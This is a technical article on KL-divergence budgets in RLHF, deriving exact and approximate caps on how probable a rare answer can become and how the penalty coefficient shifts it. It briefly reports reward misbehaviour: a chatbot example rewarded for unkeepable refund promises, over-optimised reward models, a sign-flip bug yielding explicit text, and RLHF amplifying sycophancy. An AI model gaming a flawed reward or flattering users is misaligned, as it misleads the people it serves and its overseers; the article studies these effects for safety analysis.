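# KL budgets relative to a reference policy and the probability they allow rare options

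## Reference policies, KL divergence and the idea of a budget

When developers fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward, they usually also keep it close to an earlier, fixed model. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The KL budget is the most divergence they allow. It limits how common any given answer can become after training, and the limit is tightest for answers that the earlier model almost never gave. These include some of the worst and best replies a model could produce.

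### A model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text so far. So for a fixed prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, written $\pi$. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) describes the prompt as the state and the answer as the action.

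The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen while the policy being trained changes. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has had supervised training on example answers but no reward training, though developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from the reward training.

The reward can come from a program that checks answers or, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), from people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for RLHF that has changed little since. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model, itself a neural network, learns to predict those picks and gives any answer a numerical score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then samples answers from the policy, scores them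 with the reward model and shifts probability towards those that score well.

An invented example makes this concrete. A customer writes to a shop's chatbot, "These shoes fell apart, I want my money back." Suppose that only three answers exist:

- A: the chatbot explains the rules for returns. Reference probability 0.60, reward 0.
- B: it asks for the order number. Reference probability 0.39, reward 1.
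- C: it promises a full refund on the spot. Reference probability 0.01, reward 2.

The raters liked C best, whether or not the shop can keep the promise. The reference policy's average reward is 0.41. With no limit on distance from it, the best policy always gives C, for an average reward of 2.

### KL divergence and its direction

The KL divergence of a new policy from the reference is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

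the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. It equals zero when the policies agree everywhere and is positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a policy makes every answer it still gives $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely as before (and drops the rest), its divergence is exactly one nat.

Suppose training moves the chatbot to probabilities of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20.

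| Answer | Reference | New policy | Log of the ratio | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.693 | −0.208 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.248 | 0.124 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.996 | 0.599 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.515 |

Nearly all of the KL divergence comes from C, which the new policy gives only a fifth of the time. A real model has too many possible answers to list, so trainers estimate the sum by sampling. They draw answers from the new policy, subtract each answer's log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the new policy, and average the differences. In the example, the difference is about 3 nats for a sampled C and −0.69 for a sampled A.

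The order of the two policies matters because the divergence weights each answer by its probability under the new policy. If the reference gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, any positive probability under the new policy makes the divergence infinite. As *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) notes, a finite divergence therefore requires the new probability to be zero as well, so no finite budget allows the answer.

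Exact zeros are uncommon in practice. The last layer of a language model gives every token some positive probability, and zeros appear only if a decoding rule throws unlikely tokens away. Very small numbers are routine, though. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about one in a million, and there is nothing odd about it. (This is also why "answer C" is best read as every wording that promises a refund.)

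Dropping an answer adds little divergence by comparison. A policy that always gives A drops answers that held 40% of the reference's probability, yet its divergence is $\log(1/0.6) = 0.511$ nats, almost the same as that of the policy in the table. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on stabilising reinforcement learning for language models, describes the same asymmetry, in which divergence in this direction penalises samples that are unlikely under the reference but does not penalise the loss of good answers.

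With the order reversed, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is 0.289 nats for the policy in the table. C's term is slightly negative (−0.030), and the only positive term is A's, because A has lost probability to the others. Dropping B or C would now make the divergence infinite. Other divergences treat rare answers differently again, but most RLHF work puts the new policy first, and from here on "KL divergence" without qualification means that order.

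### A cap or a penalty

The KL ball of radius $\tau$ is the set of all policies whose divergence from the reference is at most $\tau$:

$$B_\tau(\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \{\pi : \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \tau\}.$$

For the chatbot, the policy in the table and the one that always gives A both lie just outside a ball of radius 0.5 but inside one of radius 0.52. The policy that always gives C has the largest KL divergence from the reference, $\log 100 = 4.605$ nats, so a ball of that radius contains every policy.

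One way to impose the limit is to cap the divergence and find the policy with the highest average reward inside the ball. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) sets up RLHF this way. So does *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024), which averages the divergence over prompts.

Training code usually does something else. It subtracts the divergence from the reward and maximises

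$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ (many papers write $\beta$) sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. Stiennon and colleagues implement this answer by answer: each sampled answer earns its reward minus $\lambda$ times its log ratio. Take $\lambda = 1$ and the policy in the table. A nets 0.69, B nets 0.75, and C, with the highest raw reward, nets −1.00. Further training therefore pushes C back down. In fact the table's policy scores 0.385 on the penalised objective, which is worse than the 0.41 of a model that never moved. The best policy at $\lambda = 1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.346, 0.611 and 0.043 (it comes from exponential tilting, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales). Its average reward is 0.697 and its divergence 0.146 nats.

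Cap and penalty look like different problems, but every penalised optimum also solves a capped one. Gölz and colleagues, who call the result standard, include it for completeness, and for RLHF the argument takes a few lines. Let $\tilde\pi$ maximise the penalised objective for some $\lambda \ge 0$, and let $\tau$ be the divergence it ends up with. Since $\tilde\pi$ is the maximiser, any other policy $\pi$ satisfies

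$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r] - \lambda\tau.$$

Move the divergence to the right-hand side:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \le \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r] - \lambda\,\big(\tau - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

If $\pi$ lies in the ball of radius $\tau$, the bracket is at least zero, so the average reward of $\pi$ is no higher than that of $\tilde\pi$. For the chatbot, this means no policy within 0.146 nats of the reference has an average reward above 0.697.

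The converse also holds, by convex duality. Average reward is linear in the policy, the ball is convex, and the reference lies strictly inside it for any $\tau > 0$, so there is some $\lambda \ge 0$ for which the capped optimum is also a penalised optimum. When the budget is so large that the cap never binds (above 4.605 nats for the chatbot), that $\lambda$ is zero. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a closely related result for a limit on which perspectives a model's answers take. If the unrestricted optimum would exceed the cap, the cap binds exactly and corresponds to a positive penalty; a looser cap changes nothing.

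Despite this equivalence, $\lambda$ alone does not determine $\tau$. In the example, doubling all the rewards while keeping $\lambda$ at 1 raises the divergence of the best policy from 0.146 to 0.580 nats. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, also found that training runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. They therefore used a controller that raises $\lambda$ when the measured divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below, by at most 2% per step. Their targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text.

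Trained models are only approximate optima, but this matters less than it might seem for the study of rare answers, because the argument doesn't depend on how a policy was trained. Every policy lies in the ball whose radius is its own KL divergence from the reference policy, so anything true of all policies in that ball is true of it.

### Why limit the distance at all

Penalizing KL divergence from a reference policy is older than large language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the practice to earlier dialogue agents, and Ziegler and colleagues credit work by Jaques and co-authors from 2017 and 2019. Ziegler's team added a pretrained language model as the starting point and a reward learned from human choices.

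Their most immediate worry was gibberish. A model they trained against an automatic sentiment score with no penalty produced continuations such as "easily easily easily!", which scored highly. In their style experiments, they asked raters only about style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the penalty was in effect part of the task definition.

A subtler reason is that the reward is a proxy, reliable mostly on answers like those it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training summarisation policies with different penalty coefficients against one early reward model, then asking people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. Banerjee and colleagues found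 that even ten reward models with the same training data and settings gave visibly different scores to the same answers. Some of that difference is a harmless constant offset. The gap between the scores of a good and a bad answer varied much less across models, and hardly at all on reasoning prompts.

Developers also want to keep abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Banerjee and colleagues point to the "alignment tax", the loss of general capability that can follow preference training, and *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) includes a KL term to preserve such abilities while training a model on reasoning problems. By the time *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the arrangement had become a pipeline of supervised training, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. *Aligning Language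 Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a per-token penalty in the last stage for departing from the supervised model, to curb over-optimisation of the reward.

A policy can stay close to the reference and still be bad. Ziegler and colleagues report a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while it pursued the opposite of what raters wanted. Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that maximising over a smaller KL ball does not correct a faulty reward. The same paper notes that some recent large-scale reasoning runs, with rewards from fixed rules, train successfully without a KL penalty. Bounds on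 a KL ball still apply to such a model if someone measures its divergence afterwards, but the training objective does not limit that divergence.

### The question of rare options

A KL budget is a single number for the whole distribution, but developers often care about the probability of one kind of output. The shop wants to know how often its chatbot will promise refunds after training if it did so one time in a hundred before. A safety team might ask the same about dangerous instructions, and a research team about a correct proof that the reference model almost never finds.

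Making an answer with reference probability $\varepsilon$ certain requires a KL divergence of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ nats. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text would therefore be enough, if all used on one prompt, to turn an answer that the reference gives once in 22,000 tries into the only answer. A smaller budget rules out certainty but can still allow a large increase. The policy in the table raised C from 1% to 20% with about half a nat, roughly a ninth of what certainty would require, and it was not designed to minimize the divergence. The general question is how large an option's probability can become if the reference policy gives it probability $\varepsilon$ and the new policy must stay within $\tau$ nats of the reference.

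## How much probability a budget allows a rare option

The chatbot policy that raised refund promises (C) from 1% to 20% had a KL divergence of 0.515 nats. Part of that divergence came from moving probability from explaining the rules (A) to asking for the order number (B), which did not make C more likely. To find the highest probability of C that a budget allows, we need to know how much divergence raising C alone adds.

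### Merging the answers into two groups

Let $S$ be the option of interest. It can be a single answer or a whole class, such as every wording that promises a refund. The reference policy gives it probability $\varepsilon$ and the new policy gives it probability $p$. If we ignore everything about an answer except whether it belongs to $S$, each policy reduces to a yes/no distribution, and the divergence between the two is the binary KL:

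$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon) = p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Merging answers in this way cannot raise the divergence. For an answer $y$ in $S$, the new policy's probability is $p$ times the probability of $y$ given that the answer is in $S$, and the same holds for the reference with $\varepsilon$ in place of $p$. The log ratio therefore splits into $\log(p/\varepsilon)$ plus a log ratio of conditional probabilities. Answers outside $S$ split in the same way. Averaging over answers from the new policy gives

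$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon) + p\,K_S + (1-p)\,K_{\text{rest}},$$

where $K_S$ is the divergence between the two policies' distributions within $S$, and $K_{\text{rest}}$ is the same thing for the other answers. Neither can be negative, so every policy in the KL ball satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon) \le \tau.$$

For the chatbot, the binary KL is 0.429 nats. $K_S$ is zero because C counts as one answer. The conditional divergence between A and B is 0.108 nats, and the new policy answers A or B 80% of the time, so this term adds 0.087 nats. The total is 0.515 nats, as before.

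This is a case of the data-processing inequality, under which applying the same processing to samples from two distributions cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. In their graduate textbook *Information Theory*, Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) derive the yes/no version as a corollary and recommend it for events that are likely under one distribution and very unlikely under the other.

The theorem also applies when the processing is random, which is useful because nobody has a perfect detector of dangerous answers. If a noisy classifier flags a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reference's answers and a fraction $p$ of the new policy's, the same inequality limits $p$. However, dangerous answers that the classifier misses could become more common without raising $p$.

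A small change in one option's probability is poor evidence that a model has stayed close to its reference, because the binary KL for that option is only a lower bound on the full KL. For example, the policy that always gives A is 0.511 nats from the reference, but it lowers the probability of C only from 1% to zero, a binary KL of 0.010 nats.

### The exact cap

The slope of the binary KL as $p$ changes is

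$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\,\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon) = \log\frac{p\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon\,(1-p)},$$

which is zero at $p=\varepsilon$ and positive above it. The binary KL therefore climbs steadily from 0 at $p = \varepsilon$ to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ at $p=1$. If the budget is smaller than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, exactly one $p$ above $\varepsilon$ satisfies $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon)=\tau$, and no policy in the ball can give the option more. With a larger budget, the option can become certain.

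Some policy in the ball reaches this value. Polyanskiy and Wu's condition for equality is that the two policies have the same conditional distribution over answers within $S$ and within its complement. The policy that raises the option's probability from $\varepsilon$ to $p$ with the least KL divergence therefore multiplies the probability of every answer in $S$ by $p/\varepsilon$ and the probability of every other answer by $(1-p)/(1-\varepsilon)$. Both conditional divergences are then zero, so the whole budget goes toward raising the option's probability.

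To put C at 20% in this way, the chatbot would give A 48.5% and B 31.5%, which keeps their original proportions and uses 0.429 nats. With the full 0.515 nats, C could reach 22.6%, so the policy in the earlier table was only slightly wasteful.

The solution to the equation can't be written in elementary functions, but the left side is increasing, so a computer can find $p$ by repeatedly halving an interval. The table gives the largest probability that each budget allows for options of various rarities.

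| Reference probability ε | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.7% | 8.1% | 35.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.82% | 3.7% | 22.1% | 79.7% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 41.1% | 76.3% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.079% | 0.68% | 5.9% | 26.9% | 51.6% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.052% | 0.47% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 38.6% |

If the reference gives an answer once in a million tries, a policy needs a KL budget of 13.8 nats to give it every time. A budget of 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for cheerful text, would let the policy give that answer three times out of four if it used the whole budget on that answer for one prompt. Under the same condition, a budget of 1 nat would allow the answer almost one time in ten.

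These caps are worst cases. A policy reaches the cap only by using its whole KL budget on one option, and training will push it toward the cap only if the reward favors that option. But the cap holds even if the reward is badly faulty.

### The entropy inequality

For proofs and quick estimates, a formula that can be solved for $p$ by hand is more convenient. Expand the logarithms in the binary KL:

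$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon) = p\log\frac1\varepsilon + (1-p)\log\frac1{1-\varepsilon} - h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The function $h$ is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes/no outcome is. It is largest at $p=1/2$, where it equals $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it, and replacing $h(p)$ by its maximum leaves $p\log(1/\varepsilon)-\log 2\le\tau$. In other words,

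$$p \le \frac{\tau+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the entropy inequality. For the one-in-a-million answer and a budget of one nat, it gives an upper bound of $1.693/13.816$, or 12.3%, while the exact cap is 9.5%. Polyanskiy and Wu describe the same estimate as the basis of large deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with very unlikely events.

Most of the error comes from replacing $h(p)$ with $\log 2$, and some of it is easy to remove. Since $p$ is at most 12.3%, and the entropy increases with $p$ up to one half, $h(p)$ is at most $h(0.123)\approx 0.372$. Using 0.372 in place of $\log 2$ lowers the bound to 9.9%, and repeating the step with 9.9% lowers it to 9.6%.

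The second derivation goes through the Donsker-Varadhan formula. For any function $f$ that assigns a number to each answer, one half of the formula states that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^f].$$

(The other half is that a suitable $f$ brings the right side as close to the left as we like.) To prove this half, tilt the reference exponentially by $f$ to get the policy $q(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{f(y)}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^f]$. Subtracting one divergence from another gives

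$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{q}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]-\log Z.$$

Since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ is at least zero, the inequality follows.

Now let $f$ equal a constant $t>0$ on the option and zero everywhere else. Its average under the new policy is $tp$, and $Z=1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^t$. For every policy in the ball,

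$$p\le\frac{\tau+\log(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^t)}{t}.$$

Polyanskiy and Wu set $t=\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Then $\varepsilon e^t=1$, the logarithm becomes $\log(2-\varepsilon)<\log 2$, and the entropy inequality comes out again.

The longer route also shows what the simplification loses. Every positive $t$ gives a valid bound, and the best choice recovers the exact cap, because the maximum of $tp-\log(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^t)$ over $t$ is $\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ and one nat, the best $t$ is 11.56, whereas $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 13.82. Setting $t=\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is nearly optimal when the option ends up with probability one half, which is also where the binary entropy equals $\log 2$. For $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, reaching that probability takes 6.21 nats, and the entropy inequality and the exact cap then agree at 50%.

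Gölz and colleagues use a slightly looser variant. They build an example in which the reference policy divides nearly all its probability equally between two answers and leaves a tiny $\varepsilon$ for a group of others. Their proof that RLHF can serve users badly on average needs that group to stay negligible under every policy within one nat. They reduce the problem to the binary KL, much as above, and then bound its two entropy terms separately. The function $t\log t$ is never below $-1/e$, so $p\log p$ and $(1-p)\log(1-p)$ add up to at least $-2/e$, which gives

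$$p\log\frac1\varepsilon\le\tau+\frac2e.$$

At $\tau=1$ they round the right side up to 2 and conclude that $p\le 2/\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The constant $2/e\approx 0.736$ is a little larger than $\log 2$ because $t\log t$ reaches its minimum at $t=1/e$, and $p$ and $1-p$ can't both equal $1/e$. For the one-in-a-million answer, this variant gives a bound of 12.6% before rounding and 14.5% after. The difference doesn't affect their proof because they can make $\varepsilon$ as small as they like.

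### Where the simple bounds fail

At a budget of zero, the only policy in the ball is the reference itself, so a one-in-a-million option stays at one in a million. The entropy inequality gives an upper bound of $\log 2/\log(10^6)$, or 5.0%, which is correct but useless. The bound is nearly as bad at a budget of 0.01 nats, where it gives 5.1% and the exact cap is 0.16%.

Pinsker's inequality might look like the natural replacement, since it becomes tight as the budget shrinks to zero. It limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. In the present notation,

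$$p\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{\tau/2}.$$

Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Bounds Among f-Divergences*, call Pinsker's inequality the most celebrated bound of its kind, and note that it doesn't appear in the work by Pinsker that people usually cite for it. Two of his results together imply a version with the constant 1/408 instead of the correct 1/2. Csiszár and Kullback proved the modern form, and Kemperman did so independently a little later.

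For rare options, Pinsker's inequality gives a looser bound than the entropy inequality. At 0.01 nats it lets the one-in-a-million answer reach 7.1%, and above two nats its bound exceeds 1, so it rules out nothing. The bound is loose because it permits the same increase, $\sqrt{\tau/2}$, whatever the option's starting probability $\varepsilon$. An option that starts at one half can rise by about that much. With 0.01 nats its exact cap is 57.06%, and Pinsker's inequality gives 57.07%. The same increase from one in a million would require far more than 0.01 nats.

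Sason and Verdú list another bound on total variation, which limits the increase to $\sqrt{1-e^{-\tau}}$. This is always below one, so it still limits the increase at large budgets, where Pinsker's inequality does not. Like Pinsker's, it does not depend on how rare the option was. At one nat it permits an increase of 79.5 percentage points, compared with 70.7 for Pinsker's.

A quadratic approximation would at least include $\varepsilon$, but it errs in the dangerous direction. Polyanskiy and Wu show that KL divergence usually grows with the square of a sufficiently small change. Suppose a policy answers as the reference does, except that in a small share $w$ of cases it draws an answer from $S$. The approximation puts its divergence at

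$$\frac{w^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a budget of 0.01 nats and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, this approximation gives the option a maximum probability of about 0.014%. The true cap is eleven times higher, so a developer who relied on the approximation would greatly underestimate how probable the option could become. The approximation works only while $w$ is small compared with $\varepsilon$, which here means changes of much less than one in a million.

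A better bound for small budgets comes from rewriting the divergence. Define $r(t)=t\log t+1-t$. Its slope is $\log t$, so it falls until $t=1$ and rises afterwards, and its smallest value is $r(1)=0$. Sason and Verdú point out that KL divergence is the average, under the reference, of $r$ applied to the ratio of the two probabilities. (The extra $1-t$ averages to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one.) For the two merged groups,

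$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\,r\!\left(\frac p\varepsilon\right)+(1-\varepsilon)\,r\!\left(\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right).$$

Neither term can be negative. Drop the second and multiply out the first:

$$p\log\frac p\varepsilon-p+\varepsilon\le\tau.$$

This sharper form is nearly exact when the option remains uncommon. The discarded term is roughly $(p-\varepsilon)^2/2$, because the total probability of all other options has barely changed. With a budget of 0.01 nats and a reference probability of one in a million, that term is about a millionth of a nat.

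The next table compares the bounds at $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

| Budget τ | Exact cap | Sharper form | Entropy inequality | Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.157% | 0.157% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.19% | 1.19% | 5.7% | 22.4% |
| 1 | 9.51% | 9.55% | 12.3% | 70.7% |
| 5 | 41.1% | 41.9% | 41.2% | no limit |
| 10 | 76.3% | 79.5% | 77.4% | no limit |

The sharper form is closer to the exact cap until $p$ reaches about a third, and the entropy inequality is closer above that. Near certainty, both bounds are slightly too loose. The entropy inequality stops ruling out certainty at 13.1 nats and the sharper form at 12.8, although certainty requires 13.8. To get a number for a particular model, it is better to solve for the exact cap. The approximations are mainly useful for showing how the cap depends on $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$.

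### Rarity counts only through its logarithm

The maximum probability a budget allows an option depends only weakly on its reference probability $\varepsilon$. With a budget of one nat, a new policy can give an answer with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ at most 9.5% of the time, and one with $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ at most 4.3% of the time. With ten nats, the limits are 76% and 39%. In both cases, making the answer a million times rarer under the reference only roughly halves its maximum probability.

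An option's rarity under the reference policy affects the divergence only through the log ratio, which is weighted by $p$. At a fixed $p$, making the option a million times rarer adds $\log(10^6)\approx 13.8$ to the log ratio and $13.8\,p$ nats to the divergence. For $p=4\%$, that is about half a nat. The entropy inequality reflects this in the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in its denominator, which doubles when $\varepsilon$ falls from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$.

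Under the same KL budget, a rarer option can grow by a larger factor. One nat can make the one-in-a-million answer about 95,000 times as common, and the one-in-a-trillion answer about 43 billion times as common. A safety case that argues from a low starting rate ("the reference model almost never does this, and we only moved it by a nat") wrongly assumes that the budget limits the final probability in proportion to the starting one.

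It is also instructive to ask how rare an option must be for a budget to keep it below some target $\alpha$. For very small $\varepsilon$, setting the binary KL equal to $\tau$ gives

$$\log\frac1\varepsilon\approx\frac{\tau+h(\alpha)}{\alpha}.$$

A budget of one nat guarantees that an option stays at or below 10% only if its reference probability is at most about $1.8\times10^{-6}$. The limit falls to about $10^{-46}$ for 1% and about $10^{-438}$ for 0.1%. The cruder rule in Gölz and colleagues' proof, $\varepsilon<e^{-2/\alpha}$, would require $10^{-87}$ to keep the option below 1%. Probabilities this small are fine in a worst-case proof, but they are a serious obstacle for anyone who hopes a one-nat budget will limit a bad behaviour to one answer in a thousand.

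A string of about 150 tokens has a reference probability near $10^{-46}$ if each token has probability one half. But a safety team usually cares about a whole class of answers, such as all those that would help someone make a weapon, rather than one exact wording. The reference probability of that class is the sum over all its wordings. It seems unlikely that many classes worth worrying about are anywhere near that rare under a model that can write about the subject at all.

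Reducing the budget does much more. For the one-in-a-million answer, going from one nat to 0.01 lowers the cap from 9.5% to 0.16%, a factor of about 60. The sharper form explains why. With a little algebra it becomes

$$p \le \frac{\tau-\varepsilon}{W\!\left(\frac{\tau-\varepsilon}{e\,\varepsilon}\right)} \qquad\text{for } \tau>\varepsilon,$$

where Lambert's function $W(x)$ is the number $w$ that solves $we^w=x$. For large $x$ it grows slowly, roughly like $\log x$. So while the budget is much larger than $\varepsilon$ and the option remains uncommon, the cap is nearly proportional to the budget but responds to rarity only through a logarithm. With 0.01 nats, a reference probability of about $1.7\times10^{-8}$ is enough to keep an option at or below 0.1%, the target that was out of reach at one nat.

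The cap depends only weakly on the reference probability, which is convenient because estimates of that probability for a rare class of answers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a team believed an answer's reference probability was one in a million and it was really one in 100,000, the cap on its probability under a one-nat budget would rise only from 9.5% to 11.8%. The same error would matter a great deal for a claim about the reference model itself.

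## How the penalty coefficient sets the probability of a rare option

The caps derived so far assume a fixed budget $\tau$. Most training code fixes the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ instead, and the divergence then depends on the resulting optimum. When a rare option earns a high reward, a modest change in $\lambda$ can shift the optimum from a policy that hardly differs from the reference policy to one that chooses the rare option almost every time.

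### The penalised optimum

The proof of the Donsker-Varadhan formula already contains the solution. Set $f = r/\lambda$ there, so that the tilted policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right].$$

Multiplying the identity in that proof by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

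*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses the same argument. The term $\lambda\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\lambda$, so exponential tilting gives the unique optimum. Any other policy falls short of the best score by $\lambda$ times its divergence from $\pi_\lambda$. For example, the chatbot policy that promised refunds 20% of the time lies 0.166 nats from the tilted policy, so at $\lambda=1$ it scored 0.385 when the best possible score was 0.550.

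The normalising constant $Z$ cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\lambda(y_1)}{\pi_\lambda(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\lambda}.$$

So the optimum adds the reward difference, divided by $\lambda$, to the reference policy's log ratio. The chatbot's raters scored the refund promise (C) one point higher than the request for an order number (B), but the reference policy makes B 39 times as likely as C. The optimum makes C more likely than B only if $1/\lambda>\log 39$, or $\lambda<0.273$.

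*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on a toy policy over 100 tokens. One group of tokens had a reward of 0.75 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −5.95. The rule predicts that the more probable group changes at $\lambda=0.25/1.90\approx0.132$. The trained policy switched to the higher-reward group between $\lambda=0.15$ and $\lambda=0.10$, consistent with that prediction.

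By the same arithmetic, the optimal policy can give more probability to the answer people like less. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this happens whenever the reference's log probability ratio of the worse answer to the better one exceeds the reward difference divided by $\lambda$. They don't count this as a failure of RLHF, since it is the trade-off the penalised objective specifies.

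### The threshold

Now take an option $S$ with reference probability $\varepsilon$, and suppose every answer in it earns $R$ while all other answers earn 0. Adding up the tilted probabilities in $S$ gives

$$p=\frac{\varepsilon e^{R/\lambda}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon e^{R/\lambda}},\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}+\frac R\lambda.$$

The log-odds of the option rise by exactly $R/\lambda$. For small $\varepsilon$ they start near $-\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the option reaches probability one half at about

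$$\lambda^*=\frac{R}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For a one-in-a-million option with $R=1$, the threshold is $\lambda^*=0.0724$. The table shows what the optimum does on either side of it.

| λ as a multiple of λ* | λ | Probability of the option | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.145 | 0.10% | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 0.109 | 0.99% | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.087 | 9.1% | 0.95 |
| 1.1 | 0.080 | 22% | 2.5 |
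| 1.0 | 0.072 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 82% | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.058 | 97% | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 99.9999% | 13.8 |

Lowering $\lambda$ by a third, from 1.2 to 0.8 times the threshold, raises the divergence fourteenfold. The rarer the option is under the reference policy, the more sharply its probability changes with $\lambda$. Raising that probability from 10% to 90% requires cutting $\lambda$ by 27% if the reference probability is one in a million, but by only 15% if it is one in a trillion.

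Real rewards vary within a class of answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies why preference training makes models agree more with users' false beliefs. Let $m_S$ be the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over answers in the class, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ the same average over the others. Their result for the change in the class's probability is

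$$p-\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(m_S-m_{\text{rest}})}{Z}.$$

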